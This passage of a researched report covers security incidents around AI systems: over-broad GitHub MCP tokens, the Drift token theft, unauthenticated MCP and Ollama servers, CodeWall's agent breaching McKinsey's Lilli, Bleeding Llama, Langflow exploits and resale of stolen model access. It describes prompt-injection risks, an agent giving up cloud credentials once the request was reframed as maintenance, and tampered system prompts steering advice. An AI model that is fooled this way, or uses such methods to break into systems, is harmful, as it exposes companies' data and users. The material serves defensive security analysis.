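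A narrower token would also have stopped the theft. A programmer writing as losvedir, in an online discussion titled *GitHub MCP exploited*, pointed out that GitHub can issue a token for just the repository someone is working on. With such a token, the agent would have failed when it tried to open the first private repository, however persuasive the issue was. With a read-only token for all the repositories, the agent would have failed later, when it tried to create the pull request. The private data would have reached the model's input, but the agent could not have published it through GitHub.

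A token limited to one repository still leaves that repository exposed. If the token allows writing, planted text could lead the agent to add harmful code to the game. Narrow tokens are also inconvenient for a developer who works on ten projects in a day, and using one broad token is easier.

Invariant Labs considers token permissions too rigid and recommends a check by software between the agent and the MCP server. Its example rule limits an agent to one repository per session. Ordinary code compares the repository named in each call with the earlier ones, so the rule works even if the model has been fooled. The rule would also block a developer who wants to copy a fix from one repository to another. Invariant Labs sells the software that applies the rule, whereas a token with narrower permissions requires no extra product.

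### How thieves got Drift's tokens

Drift is a chat agent that companies use to talk to prospective customers. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, bought Drift's maker in 2024. Many companies connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, so Drift's systems held tokens that could open those accounts. A thief who got into Drift could use the tokens to reach many companies' accounts without attacking each company separately.

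Salesloft's *Important Update Regarding Drift Security* (2025) gives the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate the theft. An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. The intruder downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are jobs that GitHub runs automatically. The intruder also explored the systems behind Salesloft and Drift during those months, then later entered Drift's part of Amazon's cloud platform, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and took the tokens for customers' connections.

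The Hacker News (2025) reported that, as of September 2025, it was still not known how the intruder had entered the GitHub account. In its statement, Salesloft also did not explain how the intruder got from GitHub to AWS. Software repositories sometimes contain passwords to other systems, which would explain it, but Salesloft did not say that these did.

The Drift theft involved no prompt injection. The thieves did not need to send Drift's model a message or plant text for it to read. The same theft would have been possible if Drift had contained no language model, so it belongs to the route around the model. Unlike the GitHub demonstration and the other cases so far, it was a real crime with many victims.

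### What the thieves were looking for

Google's threat intelligence group reports in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) that the thieves used the tokens to query customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August 2025 or earlier until at least 18 August. They counted the records of customers, sales opportunities, users and support cases, and exported large amounts of data. They deleted the query jobs afterwards, but Salesforce's logs survived, so companies could still check what had happened.

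Google's analysts concluded that the thieves mainly wanted more credentials. After exporting the data, they searched it for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store and analyse data. Support cases can hold such secrets because customers who report a fault often send logs or settings that contain them. The Record's *Salesloft* reports that several affected companies said anything customers had shared with them in support cases should be considered compromised. A company that had never used Drift could therefore have a password stolen because it had once sent it to a supplier's support desk.

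In August, Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. In September, Google's Austin Larsen, one of the report's authors, told The Record that there were at least 700 victims. By then, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that the theft had affected them. Cloudflare, Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks and Tenable, which all sell security products, were among those that came forward. The safest conclusion is that about 700 organisations were exposed and most have not said what they lost.

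Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. Larsen and colleagues stress that the thieves did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce's main platform. The thieves' requests carried valid tokens and appeared to Salesforce to come from an approved application.

Eight days later, Google warned that the theft went beyond Salesforce. The thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email, which connects Drift to mailboxes, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens worked only for mailboxes that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not for others at the same company. This limit held even when thieves used the tokens because Google, rather than Drift, enforced it. The software firm Elastic, for example, found that one mailbox had been exposed but its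 Salesforce data was untouched.

Drift's customers could not have prevented the break-in at Salesloft, but they could partly limit what a stolen token gave access to. A company can ask whether a sales chat agent needs to read every support case, and it can keep passwords out of those cases. It also needs to know which connections exist, since a token that an employee approved years ago may still work. Salesloft took Drift offline during the investigation. In March 2026, Salesloft announced jointly with 1mind (2026), whose product replaces Drift, that it would gradually retire the chat agent.

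### MCP servers that answer anyone

The thieves had to steal tokens from Drift. An outsider can skip this step with some MCP servers, because each holds a token or password for a company's system and carries out requests from anyone who finds the server. The outsider connects with ordinary MCP software, asks for the list of tools and calls one. The server then queries the company's system with its stored credentials and returns the result. The outsider doesn't need to deceive a model, because their software replaces the client that would normally pass on a model's calls.

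Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* points out two ways MCP helps an intruder. The list of tools shows what the server can do and what inputs each tool expects, and one program can communicate with every MCP server. An intruder often has to work out such details first when a company has built its own interface.

*MCP Servers on the Internet*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, gives the largest count of 2026: 12,520 MCP services reachable without authentication on 28 April, and more than 21,000 by 6 May. The number probably did not grow that fast, because Censys had started looking for these servers only on 24 April and was still finding existing ones. Censys also never called any of the tools it saw, so some may be dummies and others may require a password to use.

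Zhou and colleagues used a stricter method and arrived at a smaller number. They took 28,715 candidates from two security search engines, sent each an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Of these, 3,233, or about 41%, offered their tools without authentication. The others required an OAuth login or a fixed key. Two researchers checked 100 of the 7,973 by hand and found only one that was not an MCP server. The search engines would have missed many servers, so 3,233 is better read as a minimum.

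In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers in July and found that 91.8% did not use OAuth. Some of those servers may still restrict access, because a server can require a fixed key instead, as 29% of those in the Fudan University study by Zhou and colleagues did. Padilla also found that about 42% of the servers in one scan had disappeared three days later, so any count goes out of date quickly.

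### What lies behind them

Most of the servers without authentication that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them, but one gave access to a company's customer database. The company had built the server for internal use and left out authentication by mistake. Anyone who connected could look up more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The researchers reported the exposure to the company, and it is listed as CVE-2025-61510.

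Wiz, which sells cloud security, went further than Censys and called some of the tools. Of the exposed servers in its data, about 70% listed all their tools to an anonymous caller, about 42% returned real data and about 10% led to a sensitive system. One server returned a named person's retirement savings balance, and another gave access to a company's internal list of security problems, including unresolved ones. Some of the servers belonged to Fortune 500 companies. Wiz also saw tools for changing or deleting records but did not try them, so how many would have worked is unknown.

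In a few cases, the server did have a model behind it. Some MCP servers include among their tools an agent that can run commands on the company's machine. Wiz asked one such agent for the machine's cloud credentials, and it refused. When Wiz described the same action as a routine maintenance check, the agent handed them over. This was direct prompt injection, and it was possible only because the server let an outsider send prompts to the agent.

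Wiz attributes much of the exposure to servers running the first version of MCP, which had no rules for authentication because its designers mainly had local servers in mind. Wiz found that nearly all the exposed servers still used that version, while Censys found about 89% of servers on the March 2025 version, which supports logins. The results may differ because the two firms' scanners proposed different versions, and an MCP server chooses its version partly by what the client proposes. Even on a recent version, a developer can leave authentication switched off.

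Servers that require a login can still have security flaws. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in how each handled logins. Some of these flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The 119 servers may not be typical, because they were the ones the researchers could register with and test fully. Akamai examined about 300 official MCP servers and found serious vulnerabilities in three. One of these, the server for the Apache Doris database system, was vulnerable to SQL injection, the older attack that prompt injection is named after.

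Misuse of a server without authentication is also hard to notice. The server sends the same kind of query with the same credentials as always, so the system behind it treats the request as authorised. Wiz notes that there are no failed logins to set off an alarm.

People are already searching for such servers. Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, examined two weeks of logs from a small web server that had no AI software on it. Requests from 49 different addresses contained a correct MCP greeting, so the senders were looking specifically for MCP servers, not just trying common web pages. Other requests looked for files where AI programming assistants store their settings and credentials. The logs cannot show who sent the requests or whether the same people got into servers elsewhere.

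## McKinsey's Lilli: a break-in that bypassed the model

The requests in Santander Pelaez's logs checked for a few known files and services, which a simple scanning program can do. An AI agent can also study one company's software and work out a way in. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how an agent did this to Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform, on 28 February 2026. The agent bypassed Lilli's model, so it didn't have to trick it.

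CodeWall is a startup that sells security testing by autonomous agents. Its founder, Paul Price, said at the time that he was its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* reports that the company has since launched with $4 million. Nearly everything known about what the agent did comes from CodeWall, which benefits if the break-in looks impressive.

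### From public documentation to the database

Lilli answers consultants' questions from McKinsey's own research and documents. The agent started with only a domain name and found public documentation for more than 200 of the platform's interfaces. Most required a login, but 22 did not. One of those 22 saved users' search queries in Lilli's database and was vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an outsider inserts database commands into text that an application handles. Security specialists have known about this type of attack since 1998, according to Security.NL's *AI-agent hackt via SQL-injection AI-platform van adviesbureau McKinsey*.

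Requests to Lilli were in JSON, a format that pairs field names with values, such as "city" with "Paris". Lilli's developers used the standard protection, which makes the database treat the values as data, but they put the field names directly into the database command. They may have assumed that the names would only come from their own web page. D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the standard protection does not cover the names of tables or columns, which developers have to secure separately.

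Scanners tend to miss this variant for a similar reason. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, explains that most testing tools try suspicious values but don't change the field names. CodeWall says that ZAP, a widely used free scanner, did not find the flaw. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and the outside testers it hired had missed the flaw for more than two years.

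It is unclear how long the flaw was open to the internet. In the thread *How we hacked McKinsey's AI platform* on Hacker News, a discussion site unrelated to The Hacker News, a commenter who claimed inside knowledge wrote that a year earlier employees could reach Lilli only through McKinsey's private network. Nobody has confirmed this. If the comment is right, the developers may have written some of the interfaces without expecting outsiders to reach the system.

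The agent recognised the flaw from the database's error messages, which repeated the field names it had sent. It made fifteen more attempts, learning more from each error, until the database returned real data. CodeWall says the agent could read and change the whole database within two hours. The agent also found that Lilli would return an employee's search history without checking who was asking.

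### What CodeWall says it could reach

CodeWall published counts of what the agent found, and most press reports repeated them.

| What CodeWall counted | Number | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million | Whether the agent read many of them or only counted them |
| Files | 728,000 | Whether it could open the files or only see their names |
| User accounts | 57,000 | Who they belonged to, since McKinsey has about 43,000 employees |
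| Document fragments | 3.68 million | Whether they were in the same database as the chats |
| System prompts and model settings | 95 configurations | How many were system prompts, and how many an intruder could change |

A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the firm stored the files separately and that they were "never at risk". CodeWall says the list of files also included download addresses, but does not say that the agent downloaded any of the files.

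Many accounts of the case mention 95 writable system prompts, but CodeWall's article does not use that phrase. It lists 95 configurations for 12 types of model, and says elsewhere that the system prompts were in the database the agent could write to. The Stack quoted Rajat Rai, a security director at another company, using the phrase, and *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), a commentary from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, repeated it as fact.

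The document fragments are the passages that retrieval adds to the model's input. McKinsey's technology chief at the time told The Stack in 2025 that the firm had processed all its knowledge this way. The approach lets an assistant search everything at once, but it also puts everything in one place for an attacker to steal.

The chats may be more sensitive than the documents. Consultants used Lilli to discuss clients' strategy, finances and planned mergers, according to CodeWall, and a question can reveal a plan that isn't in any document yet. Customers' conversations with a company's assistant need protection too. Wharton describes three databases that the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found without password protection in early 2026. They held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from the AI agents of Sears Home Services, an American repair company, along with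 customers' names and home addresses. Anyone who found the databases could read the conversations without going through a model.

### What a changed system prompt would do

Write access to the system prompts would have let an intruder change how Lilli behaved as well as read its data. With read access alone, this would have been a conventional, though very large, data exposure. According to CodeWall, the prompts determined how Lilli answered questions, how it cited sources, and what it refused to do. Because the system prompt accompanies every question, changing one sentence in it could affect every user's answers from then on.

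If an intruder added an instruction to favour one software maker in product comparisons, a consultant would see a normal-looking answer from the firm's own tool, perhaps citing real documents, and might pass the recommendation on to a client. CodeWall also warns that a changed prompt could make Lilli put confidential details into text that consultants send outside the firm. But an intruder who can already read the database has easier ways to steal data. Manipulating the advice is the greater danger because an intruder could not do that with stolen data alone.

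EchoLeak's email had to get past a filter and match an employee's question, and it affected only one conversation. A changed system prompt would face neither obstacle. The model would also receive it as the operator's instructions, so even a model that ignored every instruction planted in an email or document would follow it. D'Angelo adds that an intruder could get a similar result by changing the settings that control which documents the system retrieves.

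In most business software, an intruder who can write to the database can falsify records, but changing how the program works requires new code, which developers usually review before it goes live. If an AI platform keeps its prompts in the same database as its everyday records, the same intruder can change the platform's behaviour without that review. A company can reduce this risk by storing prompts separately and giving the application that handles requests read-only access to them. Wharton advises companies to log every prompt change and to ask after any break-in whether someone altered the model's behaviour.

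CodeWall overstates two dangers. It says a changed prompt could make Lilli ignore access controls, but this applies only to restrictions written as instructions to the model. If ordinary code decides which documents a consultant may open, changing the prompt does not change that decision. CodeWall also claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian considers this too absolute, because some companies log database changes or keep earlier versions of their settings.

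### What is confirmed

McKinsey confirmed the flaw in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), dated 11 March. It said that a security researcher had alerted it to the vulnerability and that it had fixed the problem within hours. CodeWall gives a broadly similar timeline. It emailed McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the open endpoints and removed the documentation from public view the next day.

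McKinsey also said that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. McKinsey did not mention CodeWall's counts or the system prompts in the statement. The statement covers only client data, so it doesn't contradict CodeWall's claim that the agent retrieved employee details.

Both accounts may be accurate, because a query can count the messages in a database without displaying any of them. Kiledjian criticises CodeWall for not separating what the agent could have reached from what it opened and what it copied. CodeWall's counts are mostly of what the agent could have reached, while McKinsey's investigators looked for signs that someone had opened client data. CodeWall says an attacker could have changed a prompt, but does not claim that the agent did.

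D'Angelo is a co-founder of Promptfoo, which sells security tools for AI applications. He calls the case an application security failure that reached an AI system rather than a jailbreak of the model, and Kiledjian agrees. D'Angelo notes that CodeWall did not publish the exact requests its agent sent, so outsiders cannot verify each step or the number of records. But he thinks the public evidence supports CodeWall's general description of how the agent got in.

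Lilli's database could plausibly have held 46.5 million chat messages. According to McKinsey's own case studies, which D'Angelo cites, Lilli handled more than 500,000 prompts a month. At that rate, prompts and replies would total about 30 million messages over two and a half years, and usage may well have risen higher. This doesn't show that the agent could read all the messages.

Price told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had read and amended CodeWall's article before publication. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the figures, but that doesn't mean it confirmed them. A Hacker News commenter who identified himself as CodeWall's founder wrote that a language model had drafted most of the article's factual content from the agent's findings. That makes independent evidence more important, because a model can describe a possible attack as one that happened. The AI Incident Database's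 *Incident 1412* classifies the case as an actual break-in, but the only report it lists is CodeWall's article.

The safest reading is that Lilli had a serious flaw that outsiders could reach and that McKinsey fixed quickly. CodeWall's claim about the full extent of the access remains unconfirmed. No one is known to have used the flaw maliciously, though Kiledjian doubts that the nine days between discovery and publication were long enough to establish whether anyone had.

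### How much the agent did alone

CodeWall says no person guided the agent during the attack. It says the agent found the documentation, identified a flaw that a common scanner had missed, adjusted to the error messages and combined two weaknesses. CodeWall told the Financial Times that the agent then stopped trying to access files and reported what it had found.

CodeWall says the agent "autonomously suggested" McKinsey as a target, but Price had defined the kind of target to look for, and CodeWall decided to go ahead with the attack. Price told The Stack that he had asked a model to find high-profile organisations with public policies for reporting security flaws, and had given it a few other criteria.

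Price considers McKinsey's disclosure policy explicit permission to test its systems within the policy's guidelines. Kiledjian argues that such a policy does not automatically allow someone to explore a live database, and he found no confirmation that the policy covered Lilli. Anyone who lets an agent choose targets has to settle what a target's policy allows before the agent starts, because the agent could be inside a company's systems within hours.

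The cost and speed are also hard to judge. Price says the attack used $20 worth of tokens, but that excludes the work of building the agent and any failed attempts on other companies. Kiledjian doubts that the published details support the claim of full access in two hours, because extracting data through this kind of flaw is usually slow. CodeWall has not published a full record of the agent's actions, which would show how much the agent did without help.

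CodeWall later reported break-ins at two rival consulting firms, BCG and Bain. *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, which CodeWall published in April 2026, reports that the agent found a username and password within 18 minutes in a file that Bain's Pyxis website sent to visitors' browsers. After logging in, the agent found an interface that passed commands to the database. CodeWall says the agent had learned from the earlier attacks what to look for. The database held nearly 10,000 conversations with an AI chatbot, including questions from employees of food companies about their competitors' customers. It also held more than 36,000 login tokens, each valid for a year, which a thief could have used to impersonate Bain's staff.

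According to Claw Times, Bain fixed the problems but disputed CodeWall's description of how far the break-in reached, and said Pyxis was separate from its core client systems. BCG said its case affected only an isolated store of anonymised, public data. CodeWall presents these cases as three successes out of three, but does not say how many other companies its agent has tried.

In another test, CodeWall's agent attacked both a model and the software around it at Jack & Jill, a recruitment company whose AI agents talk to job candidates and employers. The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump* reports that the agent combined four flaws, including a login test mode left switched on, and gained administrator access to a company's account within an hour. It then spent 28 rounds of conversation trying to manipulate the voice agent that speaks to candidates.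 The voice agent's safeguards held, although it accepted the caller's claim to be Donald Trump. This account also comes entirely from CodeWall.

Attackers may not need a specialised agent. In the Hacker News discussion, Willison, posting as simonw, wrote that ordinary programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex give surprisingly good results when asked to test a web application for flaws. In *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that an inexperienced attacker breached 14 companies this way, with the agents doing most of the work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to an investigation by the research group METR.

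## Model servers left open on the internet

CodeWall's agent got into Lilli through an interface that McKinsey had left without a login. Companies that run a model on their own machines often use a ready-made model server that has no login. A model server is a program that loads a model and answers requests from other programs. One of the most popular is Ollama, which is free. Anyone who can reach an Ollama server over the internet can use it, unless the owner has put another check in front of it.

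Suppose the manufacturer doesn't want to send its suppliers' prices to an outside AI company. It downloads a freely available model and runs it with Ollama on a machine it controls. The prices then stay in the company, as long as outsiders can't reach the machine.

### How a server becomes open

Ollama does not require authentication for requests to a local server. This is reasonable for a newly installed server, which accepts requests only from programs on the same computer. A single documented setting makes the server listen on the network as well.

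People have ordinary reasons to change this setting. If a developer at the manufacturer installs Ollama on a powerful machine, colleagues will want to use it from their own desks, so the developer sets Ollama to listen on every network the machine is connected to. An office firewall may still keep outsiders away, but on a rented cloud machine with a public address, the same change can let anyone on the internet reach Ollama.

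Ollama doesn't warn owners when they leave a server open to the internet, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026). LeakIX, which runs a search service for exposed systems, dates the first user requests for a built-in login to October 2023. A contributor wrote working code for one in 2024, but Ollama's founder rejected it and suggested that owners use a proxy, a separate program that checks callers before passing on their requests. He said companies want many different kinds of login, and existing proxies already handle them.

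LeakIX accepts that a proxy works but says hardly anyone sets one up, and calls the maintainers negligent. It compares Ollama with the database programs Redis, MongoDB and Elasticsearch, which also started out without protection because their makers expected people to use them on trusted networks. All three changed their defaults after attacks on thousands of servers. In January 2017 alone, attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms.

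### What an outsider can take

The loss depends on what the owner has put on the server or connected to it. If the server holds only a model, an outsider gets free computing time while the owner pays for the electricity or the cloud machine. The outsider can also copy the model, which matters if the company spent months training it for its own work. LeakIX found such private models on open servers.

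Some servers also pass requests on to commercial models, which can cost the owner far more. Marr, a security engineer at the firm Intruder, found 518 such connections to well-known models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Marr warns in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* that outsiders could use these paid services through someone else's server.

An outsider can do more harm if the server's memory or the software around it holds people's prompts or passwords. Marr found a chat page that showed a stranger's earlier conversations, apparently about a company's old software. Other chatbots displayed their API keys. The manufacturer's conversations could include the prices it had wanted to keep private.

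The worst case is a server with tools and stored credentials. An intruder could use them to reach the order database or send email, as with the MCP servers that accept requests from anyone. Companies often set up such servers with a workflow builder, a program for assembling an agent by connecting blocks on a screen. One block might be a model, another a search of the company's files, and a third the company's email account.

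### How many servers are open

The best-known count is in *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS, the research group of the security firm SentinelOne. SentinelLABS and Censys scanned for 293 days and saw 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that a little over 30% were in China.

That total includes every host that appeared during those months. About 36% appeared in only one observation, while a stable group of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Many of the hosts probably belong to individuals. Depending on how SentinelLABS classified the networks, 32% to 56% of hosts were on networks that serve homes, though these networks also have business customers.

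In the spring of 2026, Marr searched public logs of website security certificates for addresses with names that suggested AI, such as those beginning with "ai" or "llm". Among these he found more than 5,200 Ollama servers that listed a model, and he sent each one the word "Hello". The model replied without a login on 1,652 of them, or about 31%. The Hacker News (2026) published the results in May.

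A reply proves that a stranger can use the model, which is stronger evidence than finding an Ollama server at an address. A server that didn't reply may still be open, because it may have been too busy or unable to load its model. Marr concludes that the problem is growing because his 31% is higher than the 18% Cisco reported in September 2025. But Cisco found its servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, rather than through certificate logs, so the two samples may contain quite different owners.

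Other counts range from about 10,600 in Censys' *Ollama Drama* to about 300,000 in Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026). In April 2026, the newsletter writer insecurestack repeated Cisco's Shodan search and got more than 25,000 results, compared with Cisco's 1,139 (*EU's exposed AI infrastructure*).

| Source | Date | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | September 2025 | Exposed Ollama services, without suspected decoys | About 10,600 |
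| SentinelLABS | Published January 2026 | Every host seen in 293 days | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Servers without a login in its current scans | 12,269 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Results of one Shodan search | Over 25,000 |
| Marr | Spring 2026 | Servers that answered a test prompt, out of about 5,200 found by name | 1,652 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | "Internet-facing" servers, method not given | About 300,000 |

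Much of the spread comes from the length of the scan. A host online for one afternoon is included in a total collected over 293 days, but would probably be missing from a count made the next morning. Search engines also get better at recognising a program over time, and insecurestack attributes only part of the increase on Shodan to this.

Honeypots also inflate the numbers. These are fake servers that security researchers set up to record whoever contacts them, and a scanner can mistake them for real ones. Censys noticed that many of the Ollama hosts on Amazon's cloud appeared to run dozens of unrelated services at once, which a real server rarely does. It therefore excluded every host with more than 45 services.

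Cyera's figure is the newest and the largest, but nobody can check it without knowing how the firm arrived at it. LeakIX's 12,269 and the stable group of 23,000 are better guides to how many servers are open on a given day, though neither figure shows how many belong to companies.

### Why "tools" on a server can mislead

More than 48% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS scan advertised tool calling. SentinelLABS describes these hosts as configured to run code and interact with outside systems, but advertising tool calling is weak evidence of that. SentinelLABS considers the combination of tools and missing logins the most serious risk it found.

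Ollama's *Show model details* explains that a server returns a list of a model's supported features along with other facts about it. "Tools" in that list means the model can produce a tool call, whether or not anyone has connected the server to a database or an email account.

In the examples in Ollama's *Tool calling*, the program that sends the request also supplies and runs the tools. Spring AI's *Function Calling*, a guide for Java programmers, states that Ollama's interface does not call the function itself.

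At the manufacturer, the software that looks up orders would therefore be in the supplier assistant's application, which sends requests to Ollama. A stranger who found only the Ollama server could ask the model about a competitor's order, but the model couldn't look it up. The stranger could give the model other tools, but those would run on the stranger's own computer, with the stranger's access.

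SentinelLABS also found hosts that had both a chat model and an embedding model, which suggests that their owners used them for retrieval. It warns that an outsider could ask such a system for the passwords in its documents. That would work if the outsider could reach the application that searches the documents. Access to the embedding model alone would not be enough, because the documents are usually stored elsewhere.

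When Marr greeted the model on one server, it offered to help with cloud management and infrastructure deployment. The model may just have been repeating its system prompt, though the offer looks more worrying than a feature list. Marr decided that further testing would be unethical, so nobody knows whether the model could change anything.

### Bleeding Llama: prompts in the server's memory

Marr saw no immediate risk to data from the open Ollama servers, because Ollama doesn't store people's messages. But a server keeps each prompt in memory while processing it. In May 2026 the security firm Cyera described a flaw it named Bleeding Llama, which let outsiders copy parts of that memory.

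The flaw was in the code that converts models into a more compact format, and an attacker could exploit it without logging in. Ollama lets users upload a model file, which includes a figure for how much data it contains, but Ollama did not check that figure. If the figure was much too large, Ollama read past the end of the file's data during the conversion and saved the neighbouring memory in the new model. The attacker could then use Ollama's ordinary feature for publishing models to send the new model to another server.

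The copied memory could contain prompts, system prompts and environment variables, which are settings where programs often keep API keys. A stolen key could give an attacker access to another system, and the Drift thieves hoped to find such keys in support cases. Cyera considers companies most at risk if many employees share one server. It also warns companies about running programming agents such as Claude Code through Ollama, because the files these agents read pass through the same memory.

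Cyera's advisory gives no example of data taken from a real company. It also says that Ollama listens on every network by default, which contradicts Ollama's documentation. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, gives the same default as the documentation but notes that many owners set Ollama to listen on every network.

Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1. MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) gives 25 February 2026 as the date the flaw became public and includes an assessment that recorded no exploitation as of 4 May. Cyera published its advisory on 5 May, so the assessment doesn't cover the period after the flaw became widely known.

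The fix protects only those who install it. In February, about 1,000 of the servers LeakIX found were still running versions with a separate 2024 flaw that lets an outsider take control of the software's whole environment. LeakIX adds that a missing login makes every future flaw in Ollama more dangerous, because attackers can exploit it without logging in first.

### Langflow: attacks within a day

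Marr also looked for workflow builders such as Flowise and Langflow. Anyone could open 92 of the more than 2,650 Flowise instances on the internet and 25 of the more than 300 Langflow instances. The same was true of 24 of the more than 12,000 instances of Open WebUI, a chat page that people often put in front of a model server. All three programs have a built-in login, and at most about 8% of each program's instances were open, compared with 31% for Ollama. This supports LeakIX's case for building a login into Ollama.

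An open workflow builder can do more damage than hundreds of open model servers. One Flowise instance belonged to a service that provides chatbots to other businesses. It exposed how each client's chatbot worked, along with a list of stored credentials. Flowise hid the passwords and keys themselves, but Marr points out that an intruder may not need to see them, because the chatbot's tools can use them on the intruder's behalf. An intruder could also change the answers that clients' customers receive by editing the workflows.

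A flaw in a workflow builder can let outsiders bypass its login. On 17 March 2026, an advisory described a flaw in Langflow, CVE-2026-33017, that let outsiders run code on the server without logging in. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Sysdig, a cloud security firm, says Langflow ran this code without a sandbox, the usual barrier between untrusted code and the rest of a machine.

Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reports that attackers began scanning for vulnerable servers about 20 hours after the advisory. Within 21 hours they were using scripts to exploit the flaw, and then collected configuration and database files. A workflow builder may keep the credentials for its connected systems in those files, which makes them useful to attackers. A company that waited until the next day to install the fix could already have been compromised.

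Sysdig's honeypots recorded these attacks from six addresses in 48 hours. Four of the addresses sent identical requests within minutes of each other, so Sysdig thinks one person or group was probably behind all four. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 March. The agency had added an earlier Langflow flaw in May 2025.

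This is much stronger evidence of criminal interest than there is for EchoLeak, ForcedLeak or BodySnatcher, which nobody is known to have used. But a honeypot holds no company's real credentials, so Sysdig's records don't show what attackers took from actual Langflow users.

### Who was probing the decoys

GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning and attacks across the internet, set up honeypots that looked like Ollama servers. Its *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 "attack sessions" between October 2025 and January 2026. Two campaigns stood out, and GreyNoise thinks very different people ran them.

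One campaign tried to make the servers contact an outside address. The senders used Ollama's feature for downloading models from the internet to direct the server to a machine that recorded incoming requests. If a request arrived, they knew they could make the server send requests elsewhere. An attacker could use such a weakness to reach systems that accept requests only from inside a company's network. The senders tried the same technique on Twilio, a text-messaging service.

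These requests came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% had the same technical fingerprint, so the senders were almost certainly using the same tool. GreyNoise believes they were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters (people who look for flaws in return for rewards from the software's makers), because such people commonly use this method to confirm a flaw. It adds that the scale of the activity and a burst of 1,688 sessions in 48 hours around Christmas suggest they were stretching the limits of acceptable research.

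GreyNoise found the other campaign more worrying. From 28 December, two IP addresses sent requests for more than 73 models, including some from every major maker. The requests contained harmless questions, such as how many states the United States has, presumably so that the senders could learn which model was answering without triggering an alert. GreyNoise concludes that the senders were looking for badly configured proxies that would give them free use of commercial models.

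GreyNoise attributes this campaign to a professional attacker who was drawing up a list of targets. Both addresses had a long record of attempts to exploit other software, involving more than 200 known flaws. This record is good evidence of hostile intent, but GreyNoise did not identify anyone or see what happened to the list.

The two addresses accounted for 80,469 of the 91,403 sessions, or about 88%, in eleven days. A session is also not a break-in, and many consisted of a single word such as "hi". The total shows that people search persistently for open model servers, but it doesn't measure how many attackers there are or how often they succeed.

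### Reselling access to other people's models

A list of open servers is worth money if someone will pay to use the models on them. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, published on 28 January 2026, Cohen and Fogel described a business that they believe sells this access. They work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems and also ran honeypots.

The reported operation had three stages. Automated scanners searched the internet for model servers that needed no login. Two to eight hours later on average, other machines tested what the scanners had found, checking which models were available and how well they answered. A website then sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. It advertised on the chat services Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency.

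The buyer gets cheap access to a model, the seller keeps the payment, and the owner of the open server pays for the use. Stolen access is worth most when the server passes requests to a commercial provider, as with the 518 connections Marr found, because the provider charges the owner's account. Access to a freely available model is worth less, though it still saves the buyer the cost of a powerful machine.

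Cohen and Fogel trace the website to someone who uses the alias "Hecker", which appeared on the site's administration page. They link the testing machines to the site through shared infrastructure. Their evidence about the scanners is weaker and rests mainly on timing. They acknowledge that the operators may run their own scans or just read results from public search engines.

Pillar's total of 35,000 attack sessions came from several attackers over 40 days, according to the fuller version of the research by Cohen and Fogel (2026), although press reports could easily attribute them all to this one business. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for MCP servers. Pillar doesn't give the number of victims or estimate the seller's income.

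GreyNoise and Pillar may have seen parts of the same operation. One of the two IP addresses in GreyNoise's second campaign is in the range of 256 that Pillar tells companies to block because of the resale business. Neither firm makes this connection, and the overlap is not proof, since a hosting company can rent neighbouring addresses to unrelated customers.

Resale also threatens companies that intentionally let the public use their model. The targets Cohen and Fogel list include customer service chatbots with no login or usage limit. Marr also notes that people have found ways to get free answers from companies' chatbots, though many of the support chatbots he saw had sensible restrictions. The outside-only version of the supplier assistant is exposed to this risk.

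### From a model server into the company network

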